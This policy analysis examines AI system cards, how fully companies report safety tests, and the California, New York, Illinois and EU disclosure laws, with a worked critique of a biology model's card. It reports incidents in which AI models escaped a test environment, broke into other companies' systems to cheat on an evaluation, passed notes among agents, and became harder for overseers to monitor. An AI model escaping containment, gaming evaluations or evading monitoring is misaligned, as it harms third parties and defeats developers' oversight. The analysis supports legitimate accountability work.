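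All three companies changed their practice. By November 2025, Google and xAI were publishing cards on release day, as they did for Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1. OpenAI has since faced other complaints about its releases, including one under a California law, but it now publishes cards for lesser models too. Its October 2026 card for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna covers a kind of update it probably wouldn't have documented in early 2025.

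### Comparing the companies' cards

The cards from the five best-known American developers are more alike in the risks they cover than in how much evidence they give. The table compares cards from 2025 and 2026, and its rows for Google, xAI and Meta describe those companies' practices in 2025.

| Company | Models | When the card appeared | Main risks covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Within two days of release on November 9, 2026 | Biological weapons; cyberattacks; autonomy; misalignment; influence campaigns; hidden instructions that hijack an agent |
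| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | November 17, 2026 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement; deception; jailbreaks |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | Release day in November 2025, with a separate report on severe risks | Biological, chemical and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; AI research; misalignment |
| xAI | Grok 4.1 | Release day in November 2025 | Harmful requests; deception and flattery; biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks |
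| Meta | Llama 4 | Release day in April 2025 | Chemical, biological and similar weapons; cyberattacks; child safety |

The Anthropic row relies on the company's release announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and on the section headings that Mowshowitz (2026) works through in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. The two share a card, so readers have to check which one a score belongs to.

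Anthropic itself mixed up the two models' names in its June *System Card* (2026) for the first pair, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Figures in three sections named Mythos instead of Fable. Anthropic corrected them two days after publication and listed the changes at the front of the card.

That June card is 319 pages long. Its September successor, for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, has more than 200 pages, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a post on Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase. Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro had six pages. A six-page card can't contain the details that STREAM requires for even a few tests, so a very short card is a bad sign. Above some minimum, though, length is a poor guide to how well a company has reported its tests.

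Long cards contain a lot of material that has nothing to do with danger. Anthropic's June card includes a test of how well the model runs a simulated vending machine business, and its cards also assess the model's welfare. Companies also repeat material from one card to the next. Mowshowitz has read so many cards that he now concentrates on what is new.

A company can also shorten a card by moving material into another document. Anthropic's November card presents its alignment risk assessment as an update to earlier work, so readers need both. Google put its tests for severe risks in a separate report. Comparing these cards' page counts with that of a card that includes everything would be meaningless.

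A longer model card does not always score better under STREAM. The 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 was about 120 pages, several times the length of OpenAI's card for o3, but its best-reported test met a slightly smaller share of the criteria than o3's did.

A card's list of risks can mislead in the same way, because a company can cover a risk unconvincingly. Mowshowitz, for example, headed his discussion of one part of Anthropic's November card "We Are Being Gaslit Here About Autonomy Threat Model 2". A quicker way to compare two cards is to pick one danger, find the test each company relied on most for its conclusion about that danger, and see how much of the information STREAM requires about that test each card gives.

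Companies sometimes volunteer bad news. In the September card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI admitted that overseers find the model harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Gonzales (2026), reporting for the technology site eWeek in *GPT-6 Astra*, treated this admission as more important than the improvements OpenAI advertised. A company that published its card only for marketing would probably have left the admission out.

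### Public release or internal use

The disputes of 2025 were about how soon companies should publish safety test results after releasing a model to the public. A more recent dispute is about whether publication should depend on public release, since a company's staff use models before the public can, and the company may never release some of them.

The case for reporting on internal use became much stronger in July 2026. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) recounts how OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to cheat on an internal evaluation. Agents had been passing notes to one another for months beforehand, and they turned out to have breached a second company too. Claude models hacked three companies during Anthropic's testing. In September, OpenAI disclosed another escape and paused training for the second time in three months.

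None of this required releasing a model to the public, and a system card published at release would have come after the harm.

Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, argued at a briefing in Washington in September that the models companies use internally may not have gone through much safety testing and may have their safeguards turned off. He said the tests companies publish before a release may not reflect how they have used the model themselves. Chan did not tie missing safeguards to a particular incident, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both confirmed part of his account. OpenAI said it had intentionally left its safeguards off during the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic said its models were running without the monitoring and filters it uses on public versions.

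These incidents are weaker evidence about everyday internal use than they may seem, because they happened in tests, where there is a good reason to switch safeguards off. Staff who use a model to write code may work under tighter controls. But the incidents do show that a company can be wrong about how well it has contained a model, and that is enough reason for outsiders to want a report on the containment.

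Release still has practical advantages as a trigger. It happens on a definite day, and the company has a more or less final version to describe. Internally, a company may use dozens of versions at once and replace some every week. Writing a full card for each would take staff time that could go into testing, and most cards would be out of date before anyone read them. Early reports could also speed up competitors, as in Ding's model.

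These objections apply to writing a card for every internal version, but not to reporting on the most capable ones. A rule could, for example, require a company to publish a report once a model has passed one of the thresholds in the company's own framework and staff have used it for a month. OpenAI's framework already covers internal use at the Critical level, so the company would need to disclose decisions it already has to make.

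Companies publish information about internal models in several forms, but none is complete. Anthropic published risk reports in February and August 2026, and a separate one in April on Mythos Preview, a model it gave only to selected organisations. A company could start and stop using a model internally in the six months between regular reports.

OpenAI has included some information about internal use in its system cards. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI described a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks its own staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Using tasks from real work is a good answer to Chan's complaint that published tests may not resemble actual use. But OpenAI had also found Astra harder to monitor, so part of the difference could be due to misbehaviour the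 monitor missed.

OpenAI also published a statement about Astra before releasing it. OpenAI wrote that, based on tests it ran after the Hugging Face incident, the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident, and that Astra had stronger safeguards. It promised to publish details of its safety tests in the system card at launch. Before launch, the public could not examine the evidence for OpenAI's reassuring conclusion.

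Incident reports can fill in some of what the cards leave out. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in showed that its monitoring had failed to flag what the agents were doing, which is more informative about internal safeguards than a description of how they should work. But a company writes an incident report only after something has gone wrong and someone has noticed. In this case, Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack when OpenAI said its models were responsible. An internal failure with no outside victim would be much easier to keep quiet.

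## What the law requires companies to publish

California and the European Union already require the largest AI developers to report on their safety tests, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on January 1, 2027. The three state laws require companies to publish only summaries of their tests. The EU's rules call for a report much closer to a full protocol, but companies send that report to a regulator and publish a shorter version.

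### California

In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophes involving advanced AI, and convened a group of experts to propose an alternative. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, puts the group's recommendations into law and is much narrower than SB 1047. The state Assembly's Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described it as a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. AGORA's archive of AI laws includes the full text as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

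The law applies to frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 calculations. Most of its duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained such a model and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

SB 53 covers only catastrophic risk, the risk that a model contributes to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Much of a typical system card, such as tests of a model's answers to health questions and its tendency to invent facts, therefore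 goes beyond what the law requires.

A large developer must publish a safety framework that covers ten topics, including its thresholds, its use of outside evaluators and the risks from models that only its staff use. It must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

Frontier developers must also publish a "transparency report" no later than the day they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller developers need only give basic facts, such as the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, the results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and anything else it did to follow its framework. A system card that contains this information meets the requirement.

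These rules would have settled most of the 2025 disputes about late and missing model cards. Under SB 53, a company "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to outsiders for use, so Google could not have delayed its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro by calling the release experimental. A six-week delay like xAI's with Grok 4 would also break the law for any company large enough to be covered. However, each company describes in its own framework how it decides whether a modified model has changed enough to need a new report, so people could still dispute whether an update needs one.

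The public learns much less about models that a company uses only internally. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law.

Reports of "critical safety incidents" are confidential too. A developer has 15 days to report an incident to the office, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Starting in 2027, the office will publish a yearly report with anonymous, combined information about incidents.

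The law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models did not meet the reporting threshold. Three of the four kinds of incident in the law require actual harm, such as injury or death. The fourth requires a model to deceive its own developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A model that breaks into another company's computers and hurts nobody does not clearly fit any of the four.

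Developers may redact published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The law does not require anyone outside the company to check whether a redaction was justified.

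The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of any large developer's yearly revenue. Only the state's attorney general can sue for it. A company can be liable for failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident, breaking its own framework, or making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. The ban on false statements exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

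### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a stricter law than California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025. She signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). The final text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats most of SB 53 word for word, including its definitions and redaction rules.

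The differences mostly make New York's version tougher. A framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles each topic. Companies have 72 hours instead of 15 days to report an incident, and penalties for repeat violations can reach $3 million. To report on internal use less often than every three months, a company needs approval from a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

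That office can also write rules, including new publication requirements, so it could require companies to publish test protocols without the legislature changing the law. California's attorney general and Office of Emergency Services have no such power under SB 53.

Illinois was the third state to act. Governor JB Pritzker signed its law on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same core as the other two laws, with New York's 72-hour deadline and higher penalties. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the rules on frameworks and audits take effect on January 1, 2028, a year after the rest of the law.

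Illinois requires summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". This will make it easier to compare companies, but software can't recover details that a summary leaves out, such as the number of attempts or the treatment of refusals.

The law goes further by requiring a large developer to hire an independent auditor with experience of frontier model safety for a yearly audit. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted versions of everything the company has published under the law, though the company can require the auditor to read them on its premises and forbid note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish it with "appropriate redactions", along with a short summary.

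Illinois officials get the redacted report as well. The law exempts any unredacted copy they hold from public records requests, so its drafters evidently expected officials to have one sometimes. But it entitles them only to the redacted version, so the auditor may be the only outsider who sees the full findings.

The audit is also limited to whether the company has substantially complied with the law's rules on frameworks, reports and redactions. The auditor does not have to assess the quality of the company's tests.

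### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the four main duties are to test the models, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure.

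The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) explains how companies that make general-purpose AI (GPAI) can carry out those duties. Signing is voluntary. Regulators will assume that a company that follows the Code complies with the Act, while companies that don't sign have to prove their compliance in some other way.

A company that has signed must send a Model Report to the Commission's AI Office by the time it puts a model on the market. If the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, it can send the full report up to 15 business days later, but the company must send an interim version without delay. For its most capable models, the company must normally update the report at least every six months and include a log of the changes.

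The Model Report must contain all the test results that help to explain the model's systemic risks. For each test, the company describes the tasks, how it ran and scored the test, how it elicited the model's abilities, and how the scores compare with human scores, where those exist. It also compares the results across model versions and test conditions. The AI Office gets all this without redactions, except where national security law requires them.

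The company must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test, and more if the AI Office asks. GPT-6 Astra refused about 7.3% of the questions in OpenAI's virology test, so five random samples would have only about a 32% chance of including a refusal. The AI Office would need about 40 samples for a 95% chance of seeing one.

The public version can be much less detailed. Companies must publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and the summary needs only "high-level descriptions" of the results and safeguards. Companies can remove commercially sensitive information and anything that would make safeguards less effective. They don't have to publish a summary for a model that meets the Code's test for being as safe as an earlier one.

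Incident reporting is broader in the EU than in California. The deadline for a first report depends on the harm, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious damage to property. Serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, have a five-day deadline even if nobody is hurt. This seems to cover the Hugging Face break-in, if the AI Act applies to a model still in testing.

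The EU's rules have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The Next Web reports that the Commission can inspect a model, restrict its sale in the EU, and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Summaries and reruns

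The table compares the four sets of rules. The EU column describes what the Code requires of companies that have signed it.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers with revenue above $500 million and a model above 10^26 calculations | Same | Same | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 calculations |
| What the public gets | Framework; summaries of risk assessments and their results | Framework "in detail"; same summaries | Framework; machine-readable summaries; redacted audit report | Summaries of the framework and Model Report, where necessary |
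| What only officials get | Incident reports; summaries on internal use | Same | Same | Full Model Report; incident reports |
| What companies may redact | Trade secrets; material affecting security or public safety | Same | Same | Public version: commercial secrets and details that weaken safeguards. Official version: only what national security law requires |
| When reports are due | By release; incidents within 15 days | By release; incidents within 72 hours | By release; incidents within 72 hours; audits from 2028 | By release, or 15 business days later with an interim report; incidents within 2 to 15 days |
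| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| Enough for a rerun? | No | No, but the regulator could require more | No | Nearly, but only for the regulator |

None of these laws requires companies to publish a protocol that an outsider could use to repeat a test. Suppose a company wrote in its system card: "We tested whether the model could help a novice make a biological weapon, as our framework requires. It scored below our threshold. An outside firm reviewed the results." Those three sentences arguably contain the summaries SB 53 requires for that risk, but they leave out almost everything in STREAM, including the number of questions, the elicitation method and the score.

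Vague summaries also weaken the ban on false statements. If a company claims a score of 62% with five attempts per question, a reader can look for evidence that it allowed only one. A claim that a result was "below our threshold" is much harder to disprove. SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage serious risks if they report violations to the attorney general, and these employees may be the only people who can tell that a summary is misleading.

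The Code comes much closer to covering what someone would need to rerun a test. Most of the Model Report's contents match what STREAM asks companies to publish, and the AI Office can demand more samples. But the AI Office gets only descriptions and samples unless it asks for the complete questions and code.

Companies that have signed the Code must also give independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards. They can't normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days. Evaluators can use this access to run their own tests, but the Code doesn't entitle them to see the Model Report. They may have only a summary of how the company tested the model, whereas the AI Office can get the company's test protocol as well as the model.

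### The White House Accord

The US has no federal law like these. On September 29, 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Its commitments are voluntary. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.

Reuters reported the first deadlines on December 3, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

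These companies should therefore have auditors a year before Illinois requires them. But the auditors will start work a month before the standards for internal controls exist, and because the agreement is voluntary, no attorney general can fine a company for leaving it. The public benefit will depend on whether the auditors can publish what they find.

### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

The first prominent dispute under SB 53 is about a promise in OpenAI's framework. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with the law, separate from its older Preparedness Framework. OpenAI said it would assess each new model for four kinds of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It would then place the model in one of three tiers for each risk, with different precautions for each tier.

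The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged in September that OpenAI had not done this. Forlini (2026) reports in the Fortune article *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. The system cards did not mention tiers and had no sections matching the four categories.

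OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It said it still based its approach to serious risks on the Preparedness Framework, and used the newer Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its existing practices fit particular regulations. On this view, the tests in its system cards already do what the newer framework describes.

That reply is more convincing for cybersecurity and biology than for loss of control. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology under the Preparedness Framework, so readers can see how dangerous it thought the model was in those areas, even without a tier number. But the Midas Project points out that the Preparedness Framework has no assessment of loss of control. OpenAI could argue that its tests for deception and for how easily overseers can monitor the model cover that risk, but its cards still don't combine that evidence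 into the judgment that the framework promised.

OpenAI may have assigned tiers privately. The EU's Code requires companies to define measurable tiers for the main systemic risks, and OpenAI describes the document as a guide to specific regulations, which suggests that it wrote the tiers partly for Europe. It could have sent the results to the AI Office without publishing them. That would not necessarily satisfy California law, which requires a large developer to publish summaries of the assessments it conducts under its framework, along with their results. If OpenAI assessed the risk of losing control of Astra, its card should have summarised the result. If it made no assessment, it appears to have broken its own framework.

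SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, so OpenAI is bound by rules it wrote. Lawmakers did not know which tests and thresholds would make sense for future models, so they let each company choose and made its choices enforceable. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that it is "totally up to" the companies "to choose what the rules are", but that they must then follow those rules.

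This approach lets a company improve its tests without waiting for a new law. It also gives companies a reason to be vague, because a company that promises four ratings for every model can more easily break the law than one that promises "appropriate assessment". If OpenAI no longer wanted to use tiers, it could have removed them from the framework and published its reasons within 30 days. Readers would then at least have known about the change and been able to criticise it.

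Only the attorney general can sue, so the Midas Project can do no more than complain. When Fortune reported the analysis on September 14, it was an allegation that no court had considered. SB 53 ties the size of a penalty to the severity of the violation, but does not specify how to count violations of this kind. If the attorney general counted each release as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $3 million. Counting every missing tier separately would raise it to $12 million.

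### Proposals for change

OpenAI opposed SB 53 before it passed, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI as the first major AI laboratory to request changes. The company wants the law to cover frontier models during training and testing, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. It also wants stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

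The change would close part of the gap that the Hugging Face break-in exposed. But OpenAI's definition of a serious incident covers only conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. A model that disabled its own developer's monitoring would fall outside that definition if it never accessed anyone else's systems. The request covers only monitoring and incidents, so it would not make system cards easier to check.

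Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, thinks Newsom should have signed SB 1047. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) also argues for more than transparency. Before New York settled the final text of the RAISE Act, the advocacy group praised an earlier version that required reasonable safeguards and barred companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. The final Act does not include that ban. The group also wants federal agencies to be able to set formal standards and enforce them.

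A company can comply with SB 53 by following a weak framework and describing it honestly. Minimum standards would solve this problem, which publication cannot. But an agency would have to decide what counts as a good test, and it might choose badly or fail to keep up with AI. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

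In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published a report by a group led by Scott Singer on how to put SB 53 into practice. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) presents the law as an answer to a dilemma. If governments act too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence governments need. Companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies check the companies' claims.

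Ziosi and colleagues want California to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models, make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. They treat the level of detail in frameworks as unsettled and expect the state's early decisions to shape it. Some of the report's contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in those decisions. One writer is now at Anthropic, another is at the Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser to the project is at OpenAI.

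Current law does more to make companies disclose safety information than to ensure that anyone can check it. California officials receive incident reports and summaries of internal assessments, but SB 53 gives them no right to see the tests behind a published summary. The simplest remedy may be to require large developers to send the state an equivalent of the EU's Model Report. New York's new office could go further under its existing powers and require companies to publish the protocol for each test used to determine a model's risk level, with hazardous details removed.

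### Cost, conflicting laws and free speech

The cost of these laws falls on few companies. A frontier developer with revenue below $500 million has to publish only basic facts about its models, and the EU's Code lets smaller companies give less detail. Illinois's audits are probably the largest new expense. Brundage and colleagues' highest price estimate for their most limited kind of audit is about 0.1% of revenue for the smallest company that Illinois would require to have one. Illinois's audits have a different purpose, so their price may differ.

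A better argument against detailed reporting is that documenting one test can take staff away from running the next. A rule limited to the tests used to decide a model's risk level would avoid much of this work, and testers need a written protocol for those tests anyway.

Lawyers disagree about how much the state laws conflict. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues call them an "emerging patchwork", while Davis Wright Tremaine considers them similar enough to amount to a national standard in practice. The texts support the second view for now. Their central definitions and lists of required information are nearly identical, and a company can satisfy all three laws by following the strictest rule on each point. That means reporting incidents within 72 hours, describing its framework in detail, publishing machine-readable summaries and hiring an auditor. The laws could diverge once New York starts writing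 its own rules.

President Trump issued an executive order in December 2025 to discourage states from regulating AI, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later, as Levi, Cruz Melendez and colleagues (2026) note in *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law*. An executive order cannot repeal state laws, though Congress could override them. All three states allow companies to report incidents under federal rules instead, if the state finds those rules at least roughly as strict as its own.

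The objection that disclosure laws compel speech is potentially the most serious, because a court could strike down a requirement altogether. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court gave governments fairly wide freedom to make businesses disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about their services. Companies have more protection against being made to express opinions. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report on how they define and handle hate speech, extremism and disinformation.

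An AI company could argue that an assessment of catastrophic risk is also an opinion on a disputed subject. California could reply that the company chooses its own framework, and that the danger of a biological weapon is much less political than the meaning of hate speech. The company's argument is weaker against a requirement to publish test protocols. The number of questions, the prompts, the number of attempts and the score are all facts, so a law requiring companies to publish them might be easier to defend in court than one requiring companies to say how dangerous they think their models are.

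## Checking a report by reading it

Most people who have to judge a system card will never run its tests, but they can still check a good deal by comparing the card's text with its own tables, the company's previous card and the company's framework.

### A procedure for readers

1. Get the newest version of the card, its change log, the company's safety framework and the card for the previous model.
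2. Copy out the company's conclusion about each risk, and find the passage in the framework that defines that level of risk. Note any assessment that the framework promises and the card lacks, as the Midas Project did with OpenAI's risk tiers.
3. Find the threshold for each test behind the conclusion. Work out whether the model could have crossed it with luck, better elicitation or plain guessing.
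4. Look for human scores, the safeguards that were on during the test, and the prompts, tools and number of attempts. If the company does not state one of these, write "not stated" instead of assuming the usual practice.
5. List the tests that the company has added, dropped or altered since the previous card, and look for its reasons.
6. Compare the claims in the text with the numbers in the tables.

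The change log is worth reading first. Six days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI revised the card's alignment section. The company explained which tests it had built after training the model, and added that a model that shows no failures in a test is not necessarily reliable elsewhere. People who read only the original version saw a less qualified argument.

It is better to have two people check a report than one. When Reed and colleagues scored the three cards from 2025, two of them usually scored each test separately and wrote down their reasons. All three researchers then met to settle the differences, occasionally by majority vote, and sent the results to the companies for comment. They still expected reasonable people to disagree with some of their scores. A reader working alone can at least send the company a list of gaps and ask about them.

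### A worked example

GPT-Rosalind is OpenAI's series of models for biology and drug research, which only approved organisations can use. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) came out in June and is ten pages long. OpenAI made the model by giving GPT-5.5 extra training in the life sciences. It concluded that GPT-Rosalind-5.5 was High in biology and chemistry but below Critical, and published these scores:

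| Test | How OpenAI counted attempts | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | One attempt | 36.4% | 37.3% | 36.73% |
| TroubleshootingBench | One attempt | 53.31% | 44.1% | 49.58% |
| Biorisk knowledge | Consensus of 32 attempts | 81.1% | 78.3% | 81.67% |
| Virology troubleshooting | One attempt | 51.2% | 53.7% | 55.34% |
| Protein binding | Any of four attempts | 3.13% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
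| DNA sequence design | One attempt | 13.64% | 13.82% | 16.5% |

GPT-5.5 Pro uses roughly ten times as much computing power as GPT-Rosalind-5.5 to answer a question.

ProtocolQA is a good test to examine closely because OpenAI has used versions of it for years, including in October for GPT-Rosalind-6. The research organisation FutureHouse wrote it as a multiple-choice test. Each question describes a common published laboratory procedure with a serious error added, gives the result of following the flawed procedure, and asks how to fix it. OpenAI removed the answer choices, so the model has to write a short answer. McCaslin and colleagues cited this change as an example when they warned that outsiders can follow such modifications only if companies document them well.

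The next table shows how the June entry scores against STREAM. Twenty-two of the standard's 28 criteria apply to a test with written answers and no human baseline.

| What STREAM asks for | What OpenAI gives | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| The danger and the ability that the test relates to | The ability, but no attacker or weapon | Partly |
| A score that would show or rule out a dangerous ability | Nothing | No |
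| An example question and answer | A general description of the questions | No |
| Number of questions | 108 | Yes |
| Answer format and scoring | Short answers, one attempt; nothing on part marks | Partly |
| Origin and checking of the answer key | The source of the questions, but not how OpenAI decided which written answers were right | No |
| Who or what graded the answers, how, and how reliably (three criteria) | Nothing | No |
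| Exact model versions | Model names | Partly |
| Safeguards during the test | A description of the released model's safeguards only | No |
| Elicitation | Nothing on prompts, tools or time | No |
| Suitable summary scores | One score per model, with no reason for the choice | Partly |
| Margin of uncertainty and number of runs | Nothing | No |
| Results under other test conditions | None for this model | No |
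| Reason for having no human baseline | Nothing | No |
| Another point of comparison | Two other OpenAI models | Partly |
| A conclusion tied to the evidence | A conclusion, but not which tests decided it | Partly |
| Results that would have changed the conclusion | Thresholds for two other tests, but no rule for combining results | No |
| A forecast, the time allowed for review, and any disagreements (three criteria) | Nothing | No |

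The entry at least partly meets seven of 22 criteria, one of them fully. In 2025, Reed and colleagues gave the o3 card credit on 11 of 20 criteria for the same test. Different people did the scoring, so a gap of one or two criteria would mean little, but this gap is larger. OpenAI may have thought a short card was enough for a model so close to GPT-5.5, but STREAM gives no credit for information in another document.

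### What the ProtocolQA score cannot tell a reader

A reader can't tell from the June card whether 36.4% is a good score. Reed and colleagues found published expert scores for FutureHouse's original tests, but the ProtocolQA one can't be compared directly with 36.4%, because OpenAI describes the written version as harder. The virology result is easier to judge. If the test's questions were the same as those in the GPT-6 Astra card, GPT-Rosalind-5.5's 51.2% was more than double the experts' average of 22.1%.

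The card also does not show whether the extra training made the model better or worse at ProtocolQA. The 0.9-point gap between GPT-Rosalind-5.5 and GPT-5.5 is about one of the test's 108 questions. For a score near 36%, a single run of 108 questions has a 95% margin of error of about nine points either way. Refusals could also distort the comparison, because OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5, but not GPT-5.5, to answer sophisticated biology questions.

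A reader can partly infer the missing number of runs from the scores. If OpenAI had run the test once and marked each answer right or wrong, 39 right answers would have given 36.1% and 40 would have given 37.0%, and none of the three published scores would be possible. All three fit an average over three runs, with 118, 121 and 119 right answers out of 324. Part marks could also explain the scores, so it is worth asking OpenAI how it calculated them.

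The ProtocolQA scores look odd next to those for TroubleshootingBench. OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench from procedures that scientists had used themselves, with errors that take hands-on experience to spot. It should be harder than ProtocolQA, which involves finding serious errors in well-known published procedures, yet all three models scored higher on it. Their scores were also within one point of each other on ProtocolQA but as much as nine points apart on TroubleshootingBench. Perhaps the ProtocolQA grader rejects many reasonable answers, which would lower every model's score. A reader would need the answers and grades to find out.

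GPT-Rosalind-5.5 beat GPT-5.5 by 9.2 points on TroubleshootingBench, and by 63.2% to 55.8% on Labwork Bench, which covers troubleshooting in real laboratory work. Someone who looked only at ProtocolQA might conclude that the extra training had not improved laboratory troubleshooting at all. OpenAI put Labwork Bench in the section on beneficial abilities, separate from the tests for dangerous ones. Companies have a commercial reason to elicit a model's best performance in the part of a card that advertises the model, so a reader worried about danger should study that part too.

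The card's text also contradicts its tables. OpenAI wrote that GPT-Rosalind-5.5 matched or beat GPT-5.5 on every biology test except virology, but the model scored lower on three of the six. On the DNA test, which had 550 design problems, the percentages correspond to 75 successes for one model and 76 for the other. OpenAI may have treated this gap and the one on ProtocolQA as ties, which would be reasonable, but it should have said so.

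### Could the model have crossed the threshold?

OpenAI gave no threshold for ProtocolQA in the June card. It was already treating the model as High, so it is hard to see what ProtocolQA score would have changed its conclusion.

The DNA test did have a threshold. The model had to beat Ledidi, a free design program, on 80% of the problems, but it did so on only 13.64%. That gap is too wide to be due to chance. A reader could still doubt whether OpenAI tried hard enough to elicit the ability and whether the test measured the right thing.

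The protein test is a stranger case. OpenAI did not tell the model that exactly one of the five candidates would bind. A problem apparently counted as solved if any of four attempts was right, and OpenAI set the threshold for concern at 50%.

Suppose a model uses no knowledge of proteins and, because there is only one right answer, picks one protein at random on each attempt. It will fail all four attempts with probability 0.8⁴, or about 41%, so it will solve about 59% of the problems and cross the threshold by guessing.

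The models scored between 0% and 3.13%, far below what this guesser would get. They were probably naming several proteins, or none, so their low scores may partly reflect a wrong guess about how many proteins would bind. That makes the result much less reassuring than its distance from 50% suggests. The "single_true" label that OpenAI later found in its test software mattered so much because, with this scoring, the label alone could raise a model's score from almost nothing to above the threshold. A reader could have spotted this weakness in the scoring from the June card, without seeing any transcripts.

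### Changes from one card to the next

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published on October 30, lists eight biology tests. Four are the first four in the June table, including ProtocolQA, so readers can compare the two models on those. OpenAI dropped the protein binding and DNA design tests and added four others:

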